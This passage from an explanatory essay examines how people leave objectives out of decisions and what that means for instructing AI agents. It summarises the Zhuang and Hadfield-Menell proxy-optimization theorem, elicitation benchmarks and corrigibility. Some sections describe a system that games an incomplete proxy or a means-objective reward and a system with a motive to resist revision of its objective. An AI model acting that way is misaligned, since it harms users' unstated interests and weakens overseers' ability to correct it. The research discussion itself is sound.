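The simulations hold the set of options fixed, but a person who has forgotten an objective may also never find the best option. Suppose a third internship, C, scores 0.5 on pay, 0.7 on skills and 1 on the job offer. Its overall score is 0.76 when all three objectives count, which beats A and B. Its score is 0.60 when only pay and skills count, the lowest of the three internships, so Ana has no reason to look for it. If she takes A, she loses 0.18 by choosing the wrong one of her two offers and another 0.05 because she never looked for C.

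This argument assumes that people who have an objective in mind use it to find options. Gordon Pitz, Natalie Sachs and Joel Heerboth tested a version of this idea in 1980. *Effects of Solution Elicitation Aids and Need for Cognition* (Butler, Scherer and Reiter-Palmon, 2003) reports that people who saw a problem's objectives one at a time thought of more solutions than people who saw them all together. Adam Butler and Lisa Scherer found the same in 1997, although the solutions were no better. Objectives helped experts find high-quality solutions more than they helped novices, presumably because experts have more relevant knowledge for an objective to bring to mind.

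In the 2003 experiment, Butler and colleagues gave 120 undergraduates a story about a lawyer who turns down her supervisor's romantic advances and then gets worse assignments. The students wrote as many solutions as they could, with no time limit. One group saw no objectives. Another saw two conflicting objectives together, and a third saw one of them, wrote solutions, then saw the other and wrote more. Raters scored how well each solution would achieve each objective, from 0 to 3. A solution counted as effective if it scored at least 2 on both.

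The students who saw the objectives one at a time wrote more solutions, more kinds of solutions, and more effective solutions than either of the other groups. Seeing both objectives together appeared to produce a larger share of effective solutions per student. This makes sense because a student who thinks about one objective at a time can write down ideas that serve it but are useless for the other.

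Some of the advantage may have come from being asked twice, because only the students who saw one objective at a time received a second request for as many solutions as possible. A second request may not explain the whole effect, since a simple invitation to review the list added very little in the 2010 experiment on internship objectives. However, that experiment used a different task and different wording. A group that saw no objectives but was asked twice would have shown how much of the advantage came from the second request.

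The objectives particularly helped students who scored low on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy and engage in hard thinking. Students who scored high may work out for themselves what a solution has to achieve. A list of objectives might therefore be most useful to people who would otherwise give the decision little thought, and who may also be the least likely to write one.

Siebert and Keeney built on this research in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (2015). As the title indicates, they favor using objectives to create more alternatives and better ones.

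An experiment in Sweden had a less favorable result. Selart and Johansen (2011), in *Understanding the Role of Value-Focused Thinking in Idea Management*, asked human resources employees of a large organization how it could save 20,000 kronor, or about £1,500, in the coming year. The employees had 40 minutes to write down as many ideas as possible. About half of the 65 who finished received a set of objectives that solving the problem could achieve. The rest started on solutions without one.

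| | Straight to solutions | Objectives first |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 33 | 32 |
| Average number of ideas | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Average innovativeness, from 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 4.38 |

The employees with objectives wrote about 30% fewer ideas, although Selart and Johansen had predicted the opposite. They suggest that these employees needed more than 40 minutes because the method was unfamiliar and took more effort. The objectives may also have discouraged people from writing down obvious ideas. Individuals varied a great deal within each group. The reported statistics imply a standard deviation of about nine ideas, so a fair number of people with objectives must have written more than the average person without them.

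The higher innovativeness rating doesn't necessarily mean the ideas were more useful. People who went straight to solutions suggested introducing more fees and cutting unnecessary staff costs. Those with objectives suggested better leadership, more planning and bigger health programs for employees. These ideas may well be more far-sighted, but several would cost money at first, and the task was to save a small sum within a year. The raters did not score how much each idea would save.

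Selart and Johansen also supplied the objectives, which they describe as a practical compromise. In León's 1999 research, which they took as a model, people wrote their own. Those who listed objectives before solutions came up with more, and more varied, alternatives than those who began with solutions. People may get more ideas from objectives they chose themselves, or the difference may be due to the problem or the time limit.

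On balance, objectives seem to change which alternatives people think of more reliably than they increase the number of alternatives. This is still useful, because a person eventually picks only one. But in most of these experiments the researchers provided the objectives, so the results show the effect of having objectives to work from. None of the experiments compared people who had all of their own objectives with people who had only the half they could remember, which would show the effect of leaving some out.

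### Reasons to keep a list short

A longer list also has drawbacks. Fasolo and colleagues cite research from the 1970s and 1980s in which shoppers who saw more attributes for each product felt more confused and less sure that they had chosen well. Their simulation suggests one reason. When they compared 21 products on a single attribute, one product was the best. When they used six negatively correlated attributes, about 20 of the 21 had some advantage over each of the others, so a shopper could not reject any of those outright.

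A choice that feels easier isn't necessarily better, however. Ana would find it easy to choose A on pay alone. When she adds the job offer to her list, she notices a conflict that already existed between things she wants.

Simple rules sometimes outperform complicated ones by ignoring weak clues, but ignoring a fundamental objective is different, because the objective matters for its own sake. In research on judging which of two German cities has more people, rules that used only the best available clue did nearly as well as a statistical model that used nine. The simple rules did better on cities outside the original data, because the model had been fitted to accidental patterns in the weaker clues. Ignoring a poor clue loses nothing, since a clue is useful only as evidence about something else, in this case population. But if Ana wants to live near her family, she loses something by ignoring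 that objective, however well pay predicts her overall satisfaction.

Decision analysts also aim for short lists. One of them, Lawrence Phillips, called a decision model "requisite" if it was adequate for the problem. Marttunen and colleagues apply this idea to objectives, saying that a list should include the central ones without demanding excessive effort from the people who weigh them. On a very long list, many minor objectives can together outweigh the few that matter most. A short list also leaves more time to discuss each objective and makes the main trade-offs easier to see.

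The most direct challenge comes from a 1991 article by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, who found that thinking about reasons can make choices worse. In one experiment, students tasted and rated several brands of strawberry jam. Those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than those who simply tasted did. In another, students who analyzed their reasons chose college courses that matched less closely the opinions of students who had taken them.

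Wilson and Schooler argue that people give too much weight to reasons that are easy to put into words. Someone who likes a jam for a taste they can't describe may write about its lumps, then rate it by the lumps. If they are right, the students' ratings suffered because they relied too much on an incomplete list. This suggests that people shouldn't score alternatives on the first few objectives that come to mind, and that Ana might do better to follow her feelings than a list of two objectives. It doesn't show that a fuller list would also do harm. The students also wrote reasons for liking particular jams rather than objectives for a decision, and agreement with experts is an odd standard for a matter of taste.

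Using the full procedure for every decision would still be unwise, because small choices, such as which jam to buy, rarely require twelve objectives. Some objectives may also be impossible to write down, so when a score conflicts with a strong feeling, people have reason to ask what the feeling is about before acting on either.

### Gathering a long list and cutting it afterwards

A person can get the benefits of both by first listing objectives freely and then removing those that won't affect the choice. Marttunen and colleagues describe good practice as a phase that broadens the problem followed by one that narrows it.

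Keeney and Raiffa suggested a test for the second phase, which is to ask whether leaving out an objective could change the best course of action. This is the same condition that decided Ana's choice. Marttunen and colleagues believe that analysts rarely use the test because it is difficult to answer in one's head, and they offer several substitutes:

- Relevancy analysis. Experts or stakeholders rate how important each objective is and how much the best and worst alternatives differ on it. An objective that scores low on both is a candidate for removal, and sometimes one that scores low on either.
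- Correlation analysis. If the alternatives perform similarly on two objectives, the weights on those two have little effect on the result, and it may be possible to merge them. A strong negative correlation marks a trade-off that the decision maker should face openly.
- Sensitivity analysis. The analyst sets the weight of one objective at a time to zero, and then to 0.25, and looks at how the ranking of the alternatives changes.

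Setting an objective's weight to zero has the same effect on the score as forgetting the objective, so an analyst can use this check to see the effect of each omission. Ana can do a rough version on paper. If both internships would give her a substantial project of her own, she can cross off that objective. If one is near her family and the other is 2,000 miles away, she should keep "near family or friends" unless it hardly matters to her.

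When people remove objectives one at a time, these methods can miss the risk that the removed objectives would together reverse the choice. Suppose A leads B by 0.06 on the remaining objectives, and Ana has removed five minor ones, each with a weight of 0.04. If B is better by 0.4 on each of them, each would reduce A's lead by only 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.016, but all five would reduce it by 0.08, which is enough to put B ahead. It is therefore safer to check the removed objectives as a group before deciding.

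People can also cut objectives to suit themselves. Someone who already prefers option A will easily believe that the objectives favoring option B are minor. Marttunen and colleagues accept that, in public decisions, it can be sensible to keep an objective that makes no technical difference so that everyone can see it was considered.

The longer list is also useful after Ana shortens it. If both internships do equally badly on an objective, that can still prompt her to look for a third. If she finds one, she should go back to the full list, because the third may differ from the first two on an objective she had cut, and that difference could decide her choice.

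## Whether asking people can give an AI system a complete objective

When Ana compares internships herself, an objective she never wrote down can still influence her choice. If she describes what she wants to an AI agent and lets it accept an offer for her, that objective has no effect unless the agent asks her first or guesses that it matters. Forgotten objectives could therefore do more harm when people delegate a decision than when they make it themselves.

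### From a short list to a bad outcome

The argument that people can't give an AI system a complete objective by telling it what they want has five steps:

1. People who list what they want from a decision leave out objectives that they endorse when they see a fuller list.
2. People who instruct an AI system leave out objectives in the same way.
3. The system pursues only the objectives in its instructions.
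4. Pursuing those objectives makes things worse on the ones left out.
5. The harm to the omitted objectives outweighs the gain on the stated ones.

The decision experiments directly support only the claim that people's own lists of objectives are incomplete. Even this support is limited, because people may have formed some of the missing objectives while reading the list they were shown.

Nobody in those experiments wrote instructions for a machine, so the claim that instructions have the same gaps rests on analogy. Someone who asks an assistant for a cheap flight to Boston on Friday leaves a lot unsaid, but often on purpose, since any sensible assistant knows that people would rather not land at 3 a.m. People who design a large system can take months and consult others, but that may help less than one would hope, because no Seagate executive produced a complete list even with time and an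 expert interviewer.

The other three steps concern the system and the world rather than anyone's memory. The simulations in the previous section bear on the harm, but they used a fixed set of options. An agent can also create new options. For example, it could propose to a firm that Ana relocate in return for higher pay, and the resulting deal could be worse for her than any offer she already had.

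Forgetting is only one reason a system's objective might be incomplete. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare AI designers with people who draft contracts, since both have to turn what they intend into terms that someone or something else can act on. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) write that an AI system's objective can be incomplete because designers make mistakes, some things people value are hard to measure, and engineering is expensive. A designer with a perfect memory could still leave out community well-being because nobody knows how to measure it.

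### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modeled the last three steps mathematically. Their model describes the state of the world, s, by L attributes, and the designer's utility function U(s) rises with each of them. Resources are limited, which the model expresses as a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the resources are fully in use, the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

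The designer gives the system a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L). The system then gradually changes the world so that the proxy approaches its highest attainable value, or rises indefinitely if it has no upper limit.

The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. This requires no hostility towards the omitted attributes, because reducing them frees resources without lowering the score.

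That outcome may be tolerable if the floors are high enough. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is not. For any level of utility, however low, the system will eventually push the designer's utility to that level or below if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when, for each level u, the states that are both feasible and worth at least u form a compact set (closed and limited in extent). Loosely, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable.

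Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue (r), quality of engagement (e), diversity of content (d) and community well-being (w), and

U = r + e + d + w, subject to r² + e² + d² + w² ≤ 100

The proxy contains only revenue and engagement. The table shows how the system changes from a starting point with high diversity and well-being. The starting values are invented, and each attribute has a floor of zero.

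| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system does what the designer hoped, because revenue and engagement start out low and are easy to raise. Utility peaks at 20 and then declines while the proxy score keeps rising, so a designer who watched only the proxy wouldn't see the decline.

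### How much depends on the assumptions

The final loss in this example is modest, from 16 to 14.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the example meets the conditions of their second theorem, but strictly it doesn't, because squaring makes a negative value use up resources just as a positive one does. The system therefore gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero.

Unlimited harm requires that giving up more of an omitted attribute always frees more resources. Suppose there are two attributes, x in the proxy and y outside it, with x + y ≤ 0 and U = −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ. Each added unit of x raises utility half as much as the one before, and each lost unit of y lowers it twice as much as the one before. If x starts at −2 and y at 2, utility is −4.25. As x rises and y falls by the same amount, utility improves to −2 when both are zero, returns to −4.25 when x is 2, and falls to about −1,024 when x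 is 10.

If U were 2x + y instead, gaining a unit of x would always add more utility than losing a unit of y took away, and utility would rise forever. So the theorem depends on trade-offs eventually ceasing to be worthwhile, which is a reasonable assumption for many things people want. A student's first extra hour of work a week takes a small share of their free time, but the fortieth takes nearly all that is left.

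The two versions also lead to different conclusions about whether it is worth making a list more complete. In the content example, a proxy that gives equal weight to J of the four attributes leads to a final utility of 10√J:

| Attributes in the proxy | Final utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 20 |

From a start of 16, adding a third attribute turns a loss into a gain. But where an omitted attribute can fall without limit, a single omission is enough for disaster, and a designer who has remembered 95% of what matters ends up no safer than one who has remembered half. Which case applies depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall, and that depends on the system's power and surroundings, not on the list.

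Missing objectives do less harm when an agent only selects among existing options. Suppose Ana's stated and unstated objectives count equally, her options vary equally on both, and the two scores follow bell curves with a correlation of −0.5. If the agent picks the best of 10 internships on the stated objectives, its choice will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on those and 0.77 below on the unstated ones. With 1,000 internships, the averages are 3.24 above and 1.62 below. The larger search gives Ana a worse result on her unstated objectives, but the choice is still better than average overall. It would be worse than average only if the unstated objectives counted more than twice as much as the stated ones.

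A list can also mislead a system by including something it shouldn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes a system whose proxy gives a small reward for an instrumental goal (a means objective) as well as rewarding the terminal goal (the fundamental one). In the paper's main example, reaching the terminal goal earns a large reward but then keeps the system in an ordinary state for a long time. The system can get a higher average reward by staying at the instrumental goal and collecting the small reward repeatedly. Ana would make this mistake if she told an agent to strengthen her resume as well as to help her career. The agent might then keep finding certificates for her to collect. The master lists in the 2008 studies mixed means with ends, so pasting one into an agent's instructions would fill gaps but could add errors of this kind.

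### Remedies within the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze three remedies. One is to make the system leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, if the proxy values the stated attributes as the designer does. In the content example, this prevents all harm but also all benefit. Keeping diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units of resources, and revenue and engagement are already as high as the remaining two units allow. It is also hard to build a system that leaves many things unchanged when nobody has told it what they are.

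Another remedy is to let the designer look at the world at regular intervals and either change the proxy or switch the system off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because in the worst case the system destroys a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as the proxy benefits. The designer should then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity:

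sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is how much utility the designer gets from putting a little more of the available resources into it. At the start of the content example, sensitivity is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so the original proxy was right at first, and the designer's error was to keep it. The designer should stop the system when every attribute reaches 5, because all four sensitivities are then equal. For the guarantee to hold, the system must also change the world slowly enough for people to react.

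If the designer combines both remedies, the system reaches the best possible state. In each round, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and everything else stays fixed. The system could first trade diversity for revenue until both are 5, which raises utility from 16 to 18, and then trade well-being for engagement in the same way, which raises utility to 20.

These remedies suit a designer who knows what matters but can't write it all into the proxy at once. The designer has to know every attribute, including the omitted ones, and observe its current level to work out the sensitivities. People in the decision experiments, however, failed to think of some of their own objectives. If Ana doesn't think of her family when she writes her instructions, she may not think of them at the first review either.

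### Answering a model's questions instead of writing a prompt

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested whether people specify what they want more accurately by answering a model's questions than by writing a description. The study covered 388 people and three subjects: which online articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a piece of software should accept. Some participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. Others spent five minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4, which asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for them to judge.

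The participants then judged new cases. GPT-4 predicted those judgments from what each person had told it, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. Questioning led to better predictions than written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions in every subject, though the study had too few participants to establish this for moral judgments. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing descriptions, and they reported that the questions raised considerations they hadn't anticipated.

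Written descriptions did worst for email addresses, where they made GPT-4's predictions slightly less accurate than its guesses with no information. This may be chance, but Li and colleagues also noticed people contradicting themselves. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". Stating too strict a rule is a different mistake from leaving out an objective, but the cause may be similar, since university addresses had presumably not come to mind.

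The scores can't be converted into omission rates. A prediction can fail because the person left something out, because GPT-4 misunderstood what they wrote, or because they judged inconsistently. Participants also didn't see a master list of objectives afterwards. The questions did not appear to change what people wanted, since those who answered them judged the new cases much like those who wrote descriptions. It is unclear whether the questions helped people recall preferences or only got them to write down what they already had in mind.

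### Criteria that change as people see results

People may also discover what they want by looking at what a system produces. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) studied nine experienced developers using a tool for checking a language model's work. The model had extracted up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each one. The developers had up to 40 minutes to choose criteria for a good answer, mark answers with a thumbs up or down, and receive automatic checks meant to match their marks.

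The researchers observed what they call criteria drift. Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad answers, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the answers varied, they decided it was enough for most items to be. Another developer, unsure whether a brand name taken from a hashtag should count, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

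Most of the developers began with criteria the tool suggested, and eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well these matched what they wanted. They usually deleted a few and added one or two of their own. The two who marked answers before choosing criteria found this useful, and one said it revealed rules missing from the original prompt. The researchers describe a circular problem, in which people need criteria to judge answers but need to judge answers to work out their criteria.

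Someone who adds a criterion after seeing a bad answer seems to be recovering an objective they had left out. It is harder to tell why the developers relaxed a criterion from "all" to "most". They may have realized that their first rule was unreasonable, or they may have lowered their standards to fit what the model could do. The researchers doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because people adjust them to the answers they see. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep raising questions that the existing rules don't answer.

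The study is small, and the researchers chose the task, so the developers had little at stake and may have started with vaguer criteria than they would for their own products. Still, unlike the list experiments, it provides evidence that a specification can stay incomplete even when the people writing it know the technology well and have suggestions in front of them.

### How many preferences a model's questions uncover

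A model can ask useful questions and still stop too early. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures this with simulated travelers. Each traveler has 4 to 12 hidden preferences about flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars or restaurants, but begins by stating only the basic facts of the trip. An AI agent has up to 20 turns to question the traveler, search a database and recommend options.

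GPT-4o plays the traveler, who hints at a preference when the agent asks about the right subject. For example, a traveler who wants a direct flight might mention keeping a tight schedule. If the agent makes no progress for several turns, the traveler volunteers a preference. The table shows results for five of the eleven models Qian and colleagues tested, with each model limited to recommending one option for each part of the trip. An option scored 1 if it was the best available, 0.8 if it met every preference but wasn't the best, and 0 otherwise.

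| Model | Preferences revealed by its questions | Preferences volunteered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 3% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 6% | 0.32 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26% | 8% | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 13% | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 12% | 0.16 |

The eleven models uncovered an average of 16% of the preferences by asking questions. When the agents could recommend several options, Claude 4 Sonnet again did best, uncovering 31%. In the single-option test, only about a quarter of that model's messages to the traveler touched on a real preference. Allowing more turns did not reliably improve the models' scores.

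Some of the better scores also came from guesswork. GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.33 to 0.71 when it could recommend several options, although the share of preferences it uncovered fell from 27% to 15%. Claude 4 Sonnet learned the most about the travelers in both tests but did not make the best recommendations in either. An agent can therefore satisfy someone without knowing what they want, and one that learns more may not use it to make better recommendations.

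These percentages probably understate what current models can do. Much stronger models have replaced the ones in the test, and even the old models might have scored higher if they had been told to go through every subject systematically. The benchmark's preferences fall into just 24 categories, so an ordinary booking form could cover them all.

In another respect the test is too easy. A simulated traveler never forgets a preference and always has an answer when the agent asks about the right thing. A person may say that nothing else matters, then remember an early meeting only after the agent has booked the flight. *UserBench* therefore measures whether an agent asks, but not whether a person can answer. To measure both, researchers could ask people who are planning real trips to talk to an agent, then show them a master list and count the objectives that were still missing.

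Later research on agents that question users still relies on simulations. *InfoPO* (2026) evaluates a training method partly on UserGym, a set of eight simulated environments in which most episodes begin with an underspecified request and last up to 16 turns. In the travel environment, the score is how often the final decision succeeds. A higher score would mean better decisions for travelers, but it wouldn't show that the agent had learned more of what they wanted, because GPT-4o did so well by guessing.

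### Inferring what people did not say

The theorem assumes that a system ignores everything outside its proxy, but current language models are not built that way. They learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they can often tell that a person who asks for a cheap flight also wants to arrive safely. Developers encourage them to draw such conclusions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, argues that models need to understand human intentions and values as well as specific instructions, so that they can use good judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

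The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of it explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what a person intends and prefers. On this view, an instruction is one piece of evidence about what someone values, not a complete statement of it.

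The Spec also limits how far a model should go in inferring what people want. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that criticizes a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" as much as one that follows instructions only literally. A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email and help them think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. When it suspects that someone wouldn't endorse a request on reflection, it should check with them.

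Asking is a sensible response to the evidence on omissions, because people endorse many objectives once they see them, and a question lets them accept or reject an objective. But the Spec is a statement of aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as it describes.

Inference works best for objectives that nearly everyone shares and, like a model-written list, can miss those peculiar to one person. A model also can't easily tell whether someone has forgotten an objective or rejected it. If Ana has decided to spend this summer far from home, an agent that infers she wants to be near her family, as people usually do, will guide her toward the wrong choice. The agent also can't infer her view if she hasn't formed one yet.

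*Who Validates the Validators?* includes a small comparison of criteria inferred by a fully automatic tool and criteria chosen by people. On a model's descriptions of Amazon products, the tool's nine checks caught 49% of the bad descriptions, while four checks based on people's criteria caught 73%, with the same rate of false alarms. On summaries of medical calls, both approaches caught 33% of the bad summaries. The researchers chose the criteria themselves, and two of them had already graded every description, so they knew better than most users what tended to go wrong. The automatic tool is also old. Still, the product result suggests that an automatic tool can generate many plausible criteria and miss the faults that people care about.

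### Learning from choices and corrections

People who can't say what they want may still reveal it by what they choose or reject. If Ana turns down three well-paid internships in distant cities, an agent could infer that distance matters to her even though she has never mentioned it. She doesn't need to recall her objectives for this to work, since she only has to react to each offer.

Each reaction fits several explanations, though. The three firms Ana rejected may also have been large, old-fashioned or in the same industry. The agent can tell these explanations apart only by showing her options that differ on just one feature or by asking her why. It also can't learn from choices about an objective on which all the options are equally bad, such as distance when every internship it finds is far away.

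Rare problems cause a related difficulty. Suppose that 2% of a system's answers violate an objective that the user forgot to state. The chance of seeing at least one such answer among n is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 18% for 10 answers, 33% for 20 and 87% for 100. One of the nine developers thought that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. That would almost certainly bring out a problem that affects one answer in five, but would usually miss one that affects one in fifty. The rare problem may be the more serious of the two.

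A user also has to recognize the harm when it appears. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content example, the designer leaves out community well-being because it is extremely hard to measure, and might not notice it declining for the same reason. Corrections are therefore most useful when neglecting an objective causes quick, frequent and visible harm. Slow or hidden damage would remain, as would problems people had stopped objecting to because they had adjusted their standards to the system.

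Developers can also make corrections less urgent by limiting what a system does beyond its task. OpenAI's updated Model Spec expands its guidance on controlling and communicating side effects, a looser version of the rule that a system should leave alone any attributes its objective omits. Mowshowitz points out that users can now override this principle. When a system reports a side effect, its user may recognize an objective they hadn't listed, as they might when reading a master list. However, the system has to identify the effect as worth reporting.

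### Keeping objectives open to revision

If no specification is complete, a designer can plan to change it. The interactive remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model depends on such changes, and they stress that the system must not hinder people's ability to adjust its proxy. However, a system pursuing one objective has a reason to resist receiving another. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat this as part of the alignment problem and cite work on designing systems that accept interruption, shutdown and changes to their reward function, a property known as corrigibility. According to Mowshowitz, the updated Model Spec likewise requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to flag any disagreement with people's decisions.

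Unlike inference and corrections, revision doesn't require anyone to identify the missing objective in advance. Ana can stop her agent as soon as she feels uneasy about an offer and work out the reason later.

However, a right to revise helps only people who use it, and the 2010 internship experiment suggests that simply inviting people to look again does little. An agent that asked Ana every month whether her goals were still correct would probably learn of few new ones. It would do better to show her the consequences of its plans ("this job is 2,000 miles from your home address and ends three days before your term starts") and warn her that most people's instructions are incomplete. A similar warning worked well on the internship students, though nobody seems to have tested one on people instructing an AI agent.

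In the model, the improvement is also certain only if the system changes the world slowly relative to how fast people notice and respond. An agent that applies, negotiates and accepts an offer within an hour finishes before the person has had a week to reconsider. Reviews will miss harms that nobody connects with the system, and they come too late for harms that can't be undone. If Ana realizes in July that she wanted to be near her family, she can revise her instructions for next summer, but it is too late for this one. If the agent could search freely but had to ask before accepting an offer, she would have a chance to object in time.
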